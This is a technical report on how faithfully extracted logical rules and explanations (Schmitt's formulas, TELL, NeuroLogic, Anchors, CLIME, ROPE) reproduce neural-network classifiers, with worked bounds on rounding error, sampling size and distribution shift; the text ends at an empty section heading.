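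2·[x1 or x2] + 1·[exactly one of x1 and x2],

where the brackets stand for the value of the expression. The threshold needs the same rescaling. Schmitt also subtracts ½ from it, to compensate for the average loss from dropping fractions, and arrives at 2.36.

The paper tests this on two objects. At (0.8, 0.1), the network scores 3.1 and the formula scores 2.38, so both give yes. At (0.5, 0.6), the network scores 1.1 and the formula scores 2.1, and both give no.

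A single expression is therefore not the classifier. "x1 or x2" is fully true at (1, 1), where the formula's score is 2 and its answer is no. Only the weighted sum and the threshold together produce a decision. Nor is there only one way to split the sum. The 2026 paper arranges the binary digits in a three-dimensional table of cells, minterms and digit positions, and uses formal concept analysis, a method for finding the largest blocks of ones in a table, to group them. For this cell the grouping gives

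3·[exactly one of x1 and x2] + 2·[both],

which has the same value as the first version at every point. Now "both" appears with a positive weight, although the answer when both are fully true is no. A reader who took each expression as a separate reason for yes would learn different reasons from the two versions.

Something similar happens in the 2024 paper's analysis of banknotes. Reduced to two attributes, variance v and skewness s, the formula is "neither v nor s" with weight 1 plus "exactly one of v and s" with weight ½. Schmitt reads this as showing how v and s interact. But multiplying out the products gives

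(1 − v)(1 − s) + ½·[v(1 − s) + (1 − v)s] = 1 − (v + s)/2.

The products of v and s cancel, so the formula compares the average of the two attributes with a cut-off. In the classifier as a whole, the effect of one attribute does not depend on the other, although "exactly one of v and s" describes part of the arithmetic.

### When rounding can change a decision

Rounding replaces each weight by the middle of a step. If a is the smallest weight and b the largest, the range from a to b contains 2^bits steps of equal width, so no weight moves by more than half a step, or (b − a)/2^(bits+1). (Schmitt adds a tiny correction so that the largest weight stays in the top step.)

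The 2026 paper states this bound for individual weights, and it carries over to the score. The error in the score is the sum of each minterm value times the error in its weight. As the minterm values are nonnegative and sum to 1, this is an average of the weight errors, and an average can't exceed the largest of them:

|network's score − formula's score| ≤ (b − a)/2^(bits+1),

with the formula's score converted back to the network's scale. Within the cell, the formula must therefore give the network's decision wherever the network's score is further than this from the threshold.

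In the example the bound is 14/8 = 1.75, so the guarantee applies only to scores above 3.75 or below 0.25. It doesn't cover the paper's two objects, which score 3.1 and 1.1, although the formula classified both correctly. If all four corners belong to the same cell, the formula also agrees with the network at each of them, though at (1, 1) the network's score exactly equals the threshold.

At (0.9, 0.9), the minterm values are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The formula scores 2.16, below its threshold of 2.36, and gives no. If the point lies in the same cell, the network scores 2.35, above its threshold of 2, and gives yes, so the two disagree. If the cell covered the whole square, they would agree on both of the paper's objects and at all four corners but disagree on about 27% of the area.

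Adding bits quickly reduces the error bound. Five bits lower it to 0.22, which is enough to guarantee the right answer at (0.9, 0.9), and seven bits lower it to 0.055. For a given number of bits, anyone with access to the network can also count the inputs whose scores are too close to the threshold for this guarantee, without needing labels.

Because the derivation does not use the training data, the guarantee covers every input in the cell, including inputs unlike any in that data. It holds only for the complete sum, so it no longer applies if someone drops a bit level or presents only the most important expressions. The guarantee also depends on which maps were rounded. The 2026 paper rounds the map of each selected cell, while the 2024 paper rounds the maps of single units. If several of these unit maps are added to describe a cell with m active units, the total error can reach m times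 the bound for one unit.

### Banknotes

Schmitt's 2024 experiment used 1,220 banknotes, half of them authentic, with four attributes computed from images: variance, skewness, kurtosis and entropy. The network had 16 minterm inputs and three hidden units, and reached 100% accuracy. The banknotes produced four of the eight possible activation patterns.

| Activation pattern | Authentic | Not authentic |
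|---|---|---|
| 011 | 513 | 0 |
| 000 | 0 | 609 |
| 111 | 95 | 0 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 |

Schmitt took the formula from the last of these cells, which contains three banknotes, because only the second unit is active there and this unit separates the classes best. The highest bit level contributes a single minterm, in which all four attributes are low. This minterm alone reached an accuracy of 78%. Adding the second level raised accuracy to 84%, and adding the third raised it to 98%.

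None of these percentages is possible on three banknotes, where accuracy can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Schmitt must have applied the formula to banknotes from other cells, in which the network computes its score with different weights. The rounding guarantee does not cover those cells.

The formula still approximates the network outside its own cell because the network's score is additive and the second unit almost determines the class of these banknotes. That unit is active for all 610 authentic banknotes and only one of the others, so checking whether it is active would classify 1,219 of the 1,220 correctly. In cells 011 and 111, the unit's map is still part of the network's score. In cell 000, the map gives zero or less, and the network outputs "no".

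That might not hold for others. In three of the four unoccupied patterns (001, 100 and 101), the second unit is inactive, so its map contributes nothing to the network's decision. If any banknotes had one of these three patterns, the formula would be describing an inactive unit.

Since the network makes no errors on this data, the formula's accuracy equals its fidelity to the network. An accuracy of 98% on all 1,220 banknotes would mean that the formula and the network disagree on about 24 of them. But the paper describes the banknotes in the table as training data, and the four rows add up to the entire data set, so there was no held-out set.

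### Blood donors

The network had a harder task in the 2026 experiment, which was to predict whether a person gives blood from four facts: the time since their last donation, the number of donations, the total volume given, and the time since the first donation. The data contained 356 people, half of whom had donated. The network had five hidden units and an accuracy of 74%, using the score threshold that gave the best accuracy on the training data. Schmitt selected five cells to interpret.

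| Cell number | Active units | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fifth | 68 |
| 5 | Third and fifth | 63 |
| 17 | First and fifth | 62 |
| 20 | First and third | 33 |
| 28 | First, second and third | 79 |
| All other cells | | 51 |

The selected cells contain 305 people, or 86% of the data. With seven bits per weight, the formulas also reached 74%, and Schmitt concludes from this that the rounding error is small enough. The paper reports no results for people outside the training data.

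The same attribute can have opposite effects in different cells. Schmitt summarised each attribute's effect in each cell with Shapley values, which average the change in the weights when an attribute switches from low to high. For the number of donations, the value was 0.095 in cell 20 and −0.119 in cell 28. An expression taken from one cell can therefore give the wrong sign for an attribute's effect in another. A single cell's formula succeeded on the banknotes, but it cannot be expected to do so in general.

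Schmitt also rated individual expressions by their accuracy within their own cells, and found that four with an accuracy of at least 70% cover all five selected cells. This is a weak test, as cell 20 shows. Its best expression has an accuracy of 72%, but the accompanying figures imply that it predicts yes for all but one of the 33 people and classifies 24 correctly, one more than predicting yes for everyone would.

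### Why equal accuracy is not fidelity

The network and the formulas for blood donors are both 74% accurate, so each is wrong about 26% of people. These accuracies alone allow any fidelity, the share of people on whom the two agree, from 48% to 100%. Fidelity is 100% if they are wrong about the same people, and 48% if their errors don't overlap, because they then disagree on 26% + 26% = 52%. If the errors were independent, fidelity would be 0.74² + 0.26², or 62%.

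The true figure in this experiment is probably much closer to 100%, because the largest possible rounding error at seven bits is 1/256 of the range of the weights. In the selected cells, only people with scores very near the threshold could therefore receive a different answer. The matching accuracies add little evidence, since a formula unrelated to the network could have had the same accuracy.

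More generally, if a network has error rate e1 and a formula has error rate e2 on the same inputs, then

1 − (e1 + e2) ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |e1 − e2|.

The two limits coincide when the network makes no errors, as they did for the banknotes. The range between them widens as the network makes more errors, which is when an explanation would be most useful for finding out what went wrong.

Measuring fidelity directly avoids the problem. *NN2Rules* (2022), a method for turning a network into an ordered list of rules, measures fidelity on test examples and reports it separately for those the network misclassifies. Low fidelity on the misclassified examples can show that the rules match the correct labels rather than the network's outputs.

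### Rules built from the rows that the data fill

Logic Explained Networks are an influential family of models whose inputs are concepts people understand, such as "has a beak". Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, use them either as classifiers or to imitate another classifier, and extract a logical formula for each class. They count it as an advantage that anyone can apply such a formula to a test set and compute its accuracy, fidelity and consistency.

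The extraction itself depends on the data, as *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) explains for one version. The algorithm forms a minterm from each combination of true and false concepts that occurs in the data and that the network assigns to the class. It ranks the minterms by how many examples support them and joins them with "or" as long as this improves the formula's accuracy on a validation set.

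For the small two-input network and its four training points, this procedure would return "A and B". The only observed row with a yes is the one where both A and B are true, and the procedure fills every row that has no example with a no. The validation set helps only if it contains examples from those rows, and even then the criterion is accuracy, not fidelity.

In AIhub's *TELL* (2025), Alessio Ragno makes a related criticism: a formula derived after training, from the relation between inputs and outputs, may not match the model's behaviour. His alternative, the Transparent Explainable Logic Layer or TELL, gets its rules from the weights. All weights must be positive, though the constant can have any sign, and the output passes through a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1 that exceeds ½ when its input is positive. His example is the layer

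σ(5·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 2.5).

With inputs of 0 or 1, the layer outputs yes whenever the weights of the inputs set to 1 add up to more than 2.5. The first input is enough alone, and the other two are enough together, so the rule is "x1 or (x2 and x3)". Because the weights are positive, setting another input to 1 never turns a yes into a no, so the search can skip every combination that contains one already found to be enough.

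The rule agrees with the layer in all eight rows, whatever the training data contained. If no training example had x2 and x3 on with x1 off, a procedure that joins observed rows would miss "x2 and x3", but TELL would find it. Arguments for exact constructions take this form. *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) presents the layer as an answer to the lack of fidelity in earlier methods.

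TELL cannot explain an existing ReLU classifier, because the layer must be trained in this form. The reasoning also requires inputs of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a second layer computes σ(5·h1 + 5·h2 − 7.5) from the outputs h1 and h2 of a first layer. Its rule is "h1 and h2". If both outputs are 0.7, both count as true and the rule gives yes, but the sum inside σ is −0.5, so the layer gives no.

Ragno et al., in *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic*, go on to use a TELL layer to approximate the decision function of a graph neural network, which classifies structures made of nodes and links. They report faithful explanations in experiments on synthetic and real data. The rules match the TELL layer exactly, but the layer only approximates the original network, so fidelity to the network must again be measured.

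### Fidelity figures from NeuroLogic

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) measures fidelity directly. For each unit in a hidden layer, the method finds the cut-off that best separates one class from the others and uses the test "this unit exceeds its cut-off" as an atom. It records which combinations of atoms occur among the examples of each class, joins the combinations with "or", and shortens the result with a decision tree. For tabular data, a second set of decision trees restates each atom in terms of the original attributes.

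They compared the method with C5.0, a decision-tree algorithm that treats the network as opaque, and with ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN, which extract rules layer by layer. The second column below gives the share of examples in the larger class, according to their descriptions of the data.

| Data set | Larger class | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXPLAIN | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, artificial | about 50% | 53.0% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
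| MB-ER, breast cancer receptor status | about 76% | 89.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| MB-HIST, breast cancer tumour type | 91.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 89.1% | 92.0% |
| MAGIC, simulated telescope signals | about 65% | 85.4% | 87.4% | 91.5% | 90.8% |

The figures are averages over five random splits into training and test data. Geng and colleagues do not say which part they measured fidelity on. If they used the test data, the figures estimate agreement on new inputs from the same source, which is more than Schmitt's experiments provide.

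Fidelities of about 90% are not directly comparable between rows. In MB-HIST, only 8.7% of patients have the rarer tumour type. If the network predicts that type about as often as it occurs, a rule that never predicts it would have a fidelity of about 91%. Three of the methods score below that, and NeuroLogic's 92.0% varies by 3.5 points between runs. The rules could therefore be missing most of the network's predictions of the rarer type, and checking this would require a separate fidelity figure for each class.

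XOR is more informative because its 1,000 inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional box. Agreement on fresh inputs of this kind therefore estimates fidelity over the whole box, not just over the region where data happen to lie. The label is yes when exactly one of the first two attributes exceeds 0.5. C5.0 found nothing useful and returned a single rule with one condition. CGXPLAIN's rules matched the true labels more often (96.7% accuracy) than they matched the network (92.4% fidelity). If both figures come from the same inputs, then on at least 4.3% of them the rules give the true label and the network does not.

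An earlier version of the paper applied the method to a handwritten-digit classifier with four layers of 256 units, and reported accuracy instead of fidelity. On test images, the rules were 89.4% accurate and the network 97.6%. Because the network is so accurate, fidelity must lie between 87.0% and 91.7%, counting images on which the rules gave no single answer as disagreements. But the rules averaged more than 1,600 conjunctions per class, and their atoms were hidden units. When Geng and colleagues replaced these atoms with pixel templates that a person can inspect, the rules' accuracy fell to 83.4%.

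The later version also extracts rules from a language model that sorts tweets into four emotions. The model is not a ReLU classifier, but the paper again compares accuracies. The rules are 80.58% accurate and the model 80.59%, and the paper describes the rules as faithful to the model's decision boundaries. Two classifiers with these accuracies could disagree on up to 38.8% of tweets.

### Inside and outside the training range

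Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (*NeuroRule*, September 2026) deliberately tested extracted rules on inputs outside the network's training range. They used three medical data sets and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. They trained the network on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data and held back examples with extreme attribute values.

The rules come from an evolutionary search that recombines and randomly alters a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations, favouring the sets that match the network's decisions most often. Kodavanti and colleagues call this criterion accuracy, but it is fidelity on the data used for the search. In their results, they report accuracy against the true labels. The limits derived above convert some of these accuracy figures into statements about fidelity.

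| Data set, range used for training, and test inputs | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, middle 80%, new inputs inside | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, middle 80%, inputs outside | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8% to 85.0% |
| Breast cancer, middle 95%, inputs outside | 98.7% | 93.3% | 92.0% to 94.6% |
| Heart disease, middle 95%, inputs outside | 71.9% | 85.7% | 57.6% to 86.2% |
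| Diabetes, middle 80%, inputs outside | 69.2% | 70.0% | 39.2% to 99.2% |

The first two rows describe the same experiment, averaged over ten runs. On new inputs within the training range, the rules matched the network 94.7% of the time. Outside that range, they matched it at most 85% of the time, and possibly only two-thirds. A held-out test set drawn from the middle of the data would not have shown this drop. The drop does not always occur. In the third row, the network remained accurate on extreme inputs and the rules stayed close to it.

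Kodavanti and colleagues present the rules' higher accuracy outside the training range as a strength, and suggest that the rules capture general principles where the network fits noise. That is a fair reading if the rules are meant as a readable replacement for the network, but the higher accuracy is a weakness if they are meant to predict what the network will do with an unusual patient. The network was wrong about roughly a quarter of the breast cancer cases outside its training range, and in most of those cases a doctor relying on the rules would have expected it to be right.

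For the diabetes data, the two accuracies differ by less than one point, but almost any level of fidelity is consistent with them. Counting how often the formula and the network make the same decision would have measured fidelity directly, without requiring any diagnoses. Because the network can classify any combination of attribute values, including those no patient has, fidelity can also be tested beyond the available data.

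## Agreement on sampled inputs, and how it held up under exact checks

One can estimate a formula's fidelity by drawing new inputs at random from a chosen distribution, running both the network and the formula on each, and counting how often they agree. In the two-input example, a few hundred points drawn uniformly from the square will almost certainly show that "A or B" is closer to the network than "A and B", which the four training points could not show. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of inputs and the distribution they come from.

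### How many inputs to draw

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the estimate. If the n inputs are independent draws from μ, then

Pr[|estimated fidelity − true fidelity| ≥ t] ≤ 2·e^(−2nt²).

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, t is 0.01 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This requires n to be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 inputs. An error of at most five points requires 738 inputs, and an error of at most a tenth of a point requires about 1.8 million. The required number of inputs does not depend on the number of attributes, hidden units or cells.

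A tighter limit applies when the formula and the network agree on every sampled input. If they disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance that they agree on all n sampled inputs is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n (the "rule of three"). After 1,000 inputs without a disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The shortened formula "x1 exceeds 0.625, or x2 exceeds 0.625", which is wrong on 0.8% of the square, would pass a test on 100 uniform inputs 46% of the time, but would pass a test on 1,000 only about once in 2,500 attempts.

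Both results assume that nobody used the sampled inputs to choose the formula. Someone who compares 1,000 candidate formulas on the same inputs and keeps the best needs 52,984 inputs instead of 18,445 to be sure that every estimate is within one point.

Both results also hold only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. Suppose a group of cells has a total probability of 0.1% under that distribution. A sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of missing the group. If the formula were wrong everywhere in those cells, its fidelity would barely drop under the original distribution, but it would fall sharply under one that made the cells common.

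### Consistency and sufficiency

Many methods produce a separate explanation for each input instead of one formula for the whole network. Dasgupta and colleagues describe such a method as a function that assigns an explanation to every input, and they measure its faithfulness in two ways:

- **Local consistency** at an input x is the probability that another input with the same assigned explanation gets the same class as x.
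- **Local sufficiency** at x is the probability that an input to which x's explanation applies gets the same class as x, whatever explanation the method assigns to that input.

The global versions are averages over inputs drawn from μ. For a rule, local sufficiency is the same as precision.

Suppose a method explains every input in cell 00 of the small network with "not A". The network outputs "no" throughout that cell, so if no other input gets this explanation, its consistency is 100%. But "not A" also holds in cell 01, where the network outputs "yes" on 75% of the area, so the explanation's sufficiency under the uniform distribution is only 62.5%. Someone who reads "no, because x1 does not exceed 0.5" will probably apply the explanation in cell 01 too, and sufficiency reflects the resulting errors.

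If the explanations don't overlap, as with minterms or the leaves of a decision tree, consistency and sufficiency both equal the chance that two random inputs with the same explanation get the same class. This is a stricter measure than fidelity. With the four minterms over A and B as explanations, this chance is 79.7%, while the best formula over A and B has a fidelity of 86.7%. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the shortfall from 100% consistency is always between one and two times the error rate of the best possible guess from the explanation alone. Here the shortfall is 20.3% and the error rate is 13.3%.

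Their estimator uses a plain sample from μ. For each sampled input, it finds the other sampled inputs to which the same explanation applies and computes the share that get the same class. If there are none, the input contributes zero. The estimate is the average of these values, and its mean squared error is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π)·e^(−(n−1)·q(π)) )²,

where the sum runs over all explanations π, p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π, and q(π) is the share to which π applies. (For consistency, q equals p.) The second term comes from explanations that appear too rarely in the sample to assess. With k distinct explanations, a sample of k·(12/ε)·ln(3/ε) keeps the mean squared error below ε. For 64 explanations and a typical error of ten percentage points, that is about 438,000 inputs.

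Real cases can need far fewer samples. Dasgupta and colleagues trained decision trees on Adult, a census data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and used each tree as its own explanation, so the correct value was always 100%. With 64 leaves, the estimate was accurate after very few samples. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach even 90%.

The estimator fails completely if no explanation repeats. In a test on film reviews, one method explained each prediction by highlighting every word of the review. Its sufficiency is 100% by definition, but the estimate was zero. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that for some methods of this kind, no finite sample can distinguish perfect faithfulness from a value of 50%. A low estimate may therefore mean that the explanations are unfaithful, or only that they are too specific to check.

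When an explanation is an explicit rule, a program can generate inputs that meet its condition, so there is no need to wait for them to occur by chance.

### How Anchors finds a rule

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that explains the class of one input x with a rule that x satisfies, such as "if the applicant's credit score is at most 649, then bad loan". The method measures the rule's precision and coverage on inputs drawn from a distribution D of variations on x. It looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least τ (usually 95%). *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules but keeps this definition.

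The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each candidate rule's precision by drawing inputs that meet the rule's conditions and checking whether the classifier gives them the same class as x. The algorithm keeps upper and lower confidence limits for each candidate and concentrates its sampling on the leader and its closest rival, until one is clearly better or the difference is too small to matter. It then samples from the winner until its precision is clearly above or below τ. An earlier version, described in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), used Hoeffding's inequality for these comparisons. The 2018 version keeps ten candidates at each step, so that one unlucky choice doesn't ruin the search.

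For the input (0.9, 0.8) in the small network, the available conditions are A and B, and D is uniform. The empty rule has a precision of 61.7%. Adding either A or B alone raises it to 85.9%, which is still below 95%, so the search combines them and returns "if A and B, then yes", with a precision of 96.9% and a coverage of 25%.

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues instead define D by keeping the attributes in the rule fixed and copying all the others from a random row of a validation set. If the four training points serve as that set, testing "if A, then yes" means combining an x1 of 0.7 or 0.9 with any of the four values of x2. This produces points such as (0.9, 0.2), in a cell that contains no training data. The network outputs yes at every combined point, so the rule has a measured precision of 100% and the search stops at A.

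Recombining rows can therefore reveal how the network behaves in unoccupied cells, and here it would show that "A and B" is wrong as a complete formula. But it can only reuse values that occur in the data, so it would never generate (0.55, 0.2), where the rule fails. It would therefore miss that the rule's precision over the whole square is 85.9% rather than 100%.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on held-out rows from three data sets and also ran a study with human users. One of their classifiers was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units, but they do not name its activation function.

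| Data set | Average precision | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 95.6% | 7.6% |
| Recidivism (rearrest after prison) | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Lending (bad loans) | 96.7% | 16.6% |

On real people from the same source as the training data, the rules were about as precise as intended, but a typical recidivism rule applied to only about one person in ninety. More precise rules usually apply to fewer people. When Dasgupta and colleagues raised Anchors' threshold from 50% to 95% for one person from Adult, using a different classifier, the rule's precision on test data rose from 95% to 98%, but the number of people it applied to fell from 7,438 to 1,690.

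### Boosted trees and the search for a single exception

Two 2019 studies checked Anchors' rules with methods that consider every possible input. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used boosted trees, classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. They translated each classifier into logical constraints and used a solver to check whether any input meets a rule's condition but gets a different class. If so, they called the explanation "optimistic", which this report calls unsound.

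One example comes from a data set of animals. To explain why a classifier labelled a pit viper a reptile, Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same data set meets all four conditions, yet the classifier labels it an amphibian. The solver-based method replaced that rule with one that has no exceptions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

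Ignatiev and colleagues also tested LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's output around one input and picks out the most influential attributes. They treated the values of those attributes as the conditions of a rule. The table shows the share of optimistic explanations on five data sets. It also shows the average number of conditions in Anchors' rules and in rules the solver proved correct.

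| Data set | LIME, optimistic | Anchors, optimistic | Conditions, Anchors | Conditions, proved rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German (credit risk) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

On four of the five data sets, most explanations had at least one exception. Anchors allows this, because a rule with a precision target of 95% may fail for one input in twenty. In the small network, "If A and B, then yes" would count as optimistic despite its precision of 96.9%. The shares show how rarely these rules are sound, and the last two columns suggest that this is because a sound rule often needs many more conditions, which reduces its coverage. The shares do not show how often an optimistic rule is wrong, which would require counting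 its exceptions.

### Counting the exceptions in binarized networks

Model counting means counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, by Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, applied it to binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. A unit in such a network is active when enough of its inputs have the right sign, a condition that translates directly into propositional logic.

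They joined three formulas with "and": one for the network, one for the rule's condition, and one for the inputs that count as valid. The rule's precision is then

(number of valid inputs that meet the condition and get the rule's class) / (number of valid inputs that meet the condition).

On the four 0/1 inputs of the small network, for example, the rule "if not A, then no" applies to (0, 0) and (0, 1). The network gives no only at (0, 0), so the precision is 1/2. A real network has far too many inputs to list, and exact counting programs were too slow for the networks in the study. Narodytska and colleagues therefore used an approximate counter. Its formal guarantee is weak, with only 80% confidence that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value. They relied instead on earlier tests, in which the typical error was about 4%.

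They trained one network on each of three data sets and generated 300 rules for each network, with a precision target of 95%. Anchors estimated the rules' average precision at over 99%, but the counts gave much lower values.

| Data set | Average gap, all inputs | Implied precision | Average gap, nearby inputs | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 34 points | about 65% | 20 points | about 79% |
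| Recidivism | 25 points | about 74% | 21 points | about 78% |
| Lending | 13 points | about 86% | 8 points | about 91% |

The implied precisions assume an estimate of 99% that is always too high. "Nearby" inputs meet the rule's condition and differ from the original input in at most half of the remaining attributes. Even among these inputs, the rules for Adult and recidivism failed for about one in five.

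Neither study tested a ReLU network. Boosted trees give a constant score within each block of inputs, and binarized networks accept only discrete inputs, whereas a ReLU network's score varies within a cell. But the gaps probably come less from the type of classifier than from the choice of inputs. The exact counts weighted every combination of attribute values equally, while Anchors estimated precision from recombined rows of real data. Any classifier can behave differently on these two sets of inputs, so a similar gap is plausible for ReLU networks, though its size can't be inferred from these studies.

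### Inputs that never occur

Most combinations of attribute values never occur in practice. After preprocessing, Adult has 12 attributes and 5,579 distinct rows. Even if each attribute had only three possible values, there would be 531,441 combinations, and the data would fill about 1% of them. The rest would include people whose relationship is "husband" and marital status is "never married". A defender of Anchors can argue that a rule's failures on such people are irrelevant, because no bank or census office will meet one. Results on held-out rows support this argument. On Adult, the rules for Ribeiro and colleagues' neural network had a precision of 95.6% on real people, while the rules for the binarized network had an implied precision of 65% over all combinations. This comparison is only suggestive because the networks were different.

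Uniform sampling has the same weakness. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) reports tests of explanations for neural networks on 25 data sets. The experimenters divided each attribute into three bins, converted the result to 0/1 features, and measured errors on 1,000 uniformly random settings of those features. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 samples are enough to estimate an agreement rate to within 4.3 percentage points. But if each bin has its own feature, as is usual, a uniform draw places a given attribute in exactly one bin only three times in eight. With ten attributes, about one draw in 18,000 describes a possible record. Ignatiev and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring exactly one feature per categorical attribute to be true.

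Narodytska and colleagues anticipated the need for such restrictions, so their method includes a formula for valid inputs. They acknowledged that writing one for images may be impossible and left the general problem to others. Their restriction to nearby inputs narrowed the gaps, but nearby inputs can also be impossible. For example, changing only a married man's marital status to "never married" leaves him still recorded as a husband.

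*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) introduced CLIME, a tool that lets users state the restrictions themselves, as any Boolean constraint on the inputs. CLIME draws almost uniformly from the inputs that satisfy the constraint and fits a LIME-style linear model to them. It then estimates the linear model's fidelity to the classifier within that set, with a stated error and confidence. To check only whether fidelity falls below a threshold, a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality is enough, which reduces the number of inputs needed for a one-point margin at 95% confidence from 18,445 to 14,979. Unlike the 2019 counting method, CLIME doesn't require the classifier as a logical formula, and it was 7.5 times faster on average on test cases from that study.

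One test used random forests that predict whether a bank's client will open a deposit. The constraints ruled out impossible records, such as a client with no previous contact but a known date of last contact, and also assumed that students are unmarried and under 35. Excluding records that broke these constraints changed the explanations' average fidelity only from 90% to 89%, whereas considering only clients the bank had never contacted raised it to 98%.

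Another approach is to learn the distribution of plausible inputs from data. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) did this for black-and-white images of handwritten 3s and 5s. It trained a generative model to produce new images similar to the real ones, then drew images from it that matched the pixels fixed by each of Anchors' rules. The rules' precision on these images was much lower than the 95% target. The generative model only approximates real handwriting, but this result is harder to dismiss than the 2019 counts because the test images at least resembled digits.

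*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) compared Anchors' rules for decision trees with exact calculations, using both the data distribution and uniform sampling. It reports that the rules were neither precise nor short in either setting, and that they often included attributes that played no part in the tree's decision. It also notes that Anchors' software can generate samples outside the input distribution, as one would expect when rows are recombined.

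Sampling can be reliable, however. In preliminary tests for *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023), sampling and approximate model counting gave similar results for precision thresholds up to 97%. The two should agree when they use the same set of inputs, so a large gap is a reason to check whether the distributions differ or the search is faulty.

Sampling impossible inputs can also let a classifier deceive the explanation method. Shrotri and colleagues examined a type of classifier that other researchers had designed to do this. It decides realistic cases by race but switches to an irrelevant attribute when it detects an artificial input of the kind LIME generates. On recidivism data, all 200 of LIME's explanations ranked the irrelevant attribute first. When CLIME sampled only inputs within two changes of real records, race came first in 60% of its explanations. A fidelity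 score would not have exposed the deception, because LIME's explanations accurately described the classifier's behaviour on artificial inputs.

Tests on realistic inputs are therefore more useful than uniform counts for predicting the decision on the next loan applicant. The 2019 results still matter for this purpose, because a 99% estimate from Anchors is weak evidence about how the network behaves outside the inputs used to obtain it. Uniform counts are more relevant to a security audit, where someone may deliberately construct an unusual input and even a single exception may be important.

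### When the source of inputs changes

A formula can have perfect fidelity on today's data and still use the wrong attribute. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example in which two attributes, x1 and x2, always have the same value. The classifier predicts yes when x2 is at least 0, while the explanation predicts yes when x1 is at least 0. The classifier and explanation agree on every input from this source, so no number of samples would reveal the difference. If the attributes later become independent, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, fidelity falls to 50%.

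Their remedy, called ROPE, chooses the explanation with the lowest error under the worst of a set of possible shifts. A shift moves all inputs by the same amount δ, where δ may change only a few attributes substantially. Finding the worst shift is difficult, so ROPE minimises a quantity that can't be smaller than the worst-case error:

average over inputs x of [ the largest error at x + δ, over all permitted δ ].

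This amounts to testing the explanation on each input and on altered versions of it. In the example, changing x1 from 1 to −1 while x2 stays at 1 changes the explanation's answer but not the classifier's. For classifiers and explanations with numerical outputs, Lakkaraju and colleagues prove a guarantee that ordinary fidelity does not provide. If this average is at most ε and the permitted shifts include changing a single attribute, then the effects of that change on the explanation and on the classifier differ by at most 2ε on average.

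They tested ROPE on data from healthcare, criminal justice and education, building explanations for one group, such as patients from one county, and measuring fidelity on another. They report that ROPE's explanations lost substantially less fidelity on the new group than those of LIME and of SHAP, a related method that assigns each attribute a share of the credit for a prediction. On the original group, ROPE's fidelity was at least as high as that of the other two methods.

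Dasgupta and colleagues showed that a shift can also change which method is most consistent. They split people from Adult into two groups with different proportions of high earners and measured the consistency of four methods in each. Anchors scored highest in one group (93.4%) and SHAP in the other (88.5%).

Fidelity sometimes fell sharply outside the training range in the more recent experiments on ReLU networks by Eshbaugh (2025) and by Kodavanti and colleagues (2026), described earlier. Eshbaugh's house-price imitation lost fidelity in the poorest districts but not in the richest, so the loss depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size.

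A sampling test provides some protection against moderate shifts. If no group of inputs becomes more than r times as common, the disagreement rate rises by at most a factor of r. A formula that matched the network on all 1,000 sampled inputs has a disagreement rate of at most about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, so it will disagree on at most about 3% of inputs after any shift that makes no group more than ten times as common. But if the new source produces inputs that the old one never did, no finite r applies, and the formula could be wrong on all of those inputs, however large the original sample was.

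## Proof over the whole input space

A sampling test can miss a region where the formula and the network disagree, however many inputs it draws. Such a region can be ruled out with a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that none exist. To check a formula, one uses the solver to search for a counterexample, meaning a permitted input on which the formula and the network give different decisions. If the solver proves that none exists, the two agree on every permitted input, whatever the input distribution.

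### Turning the question into constraints

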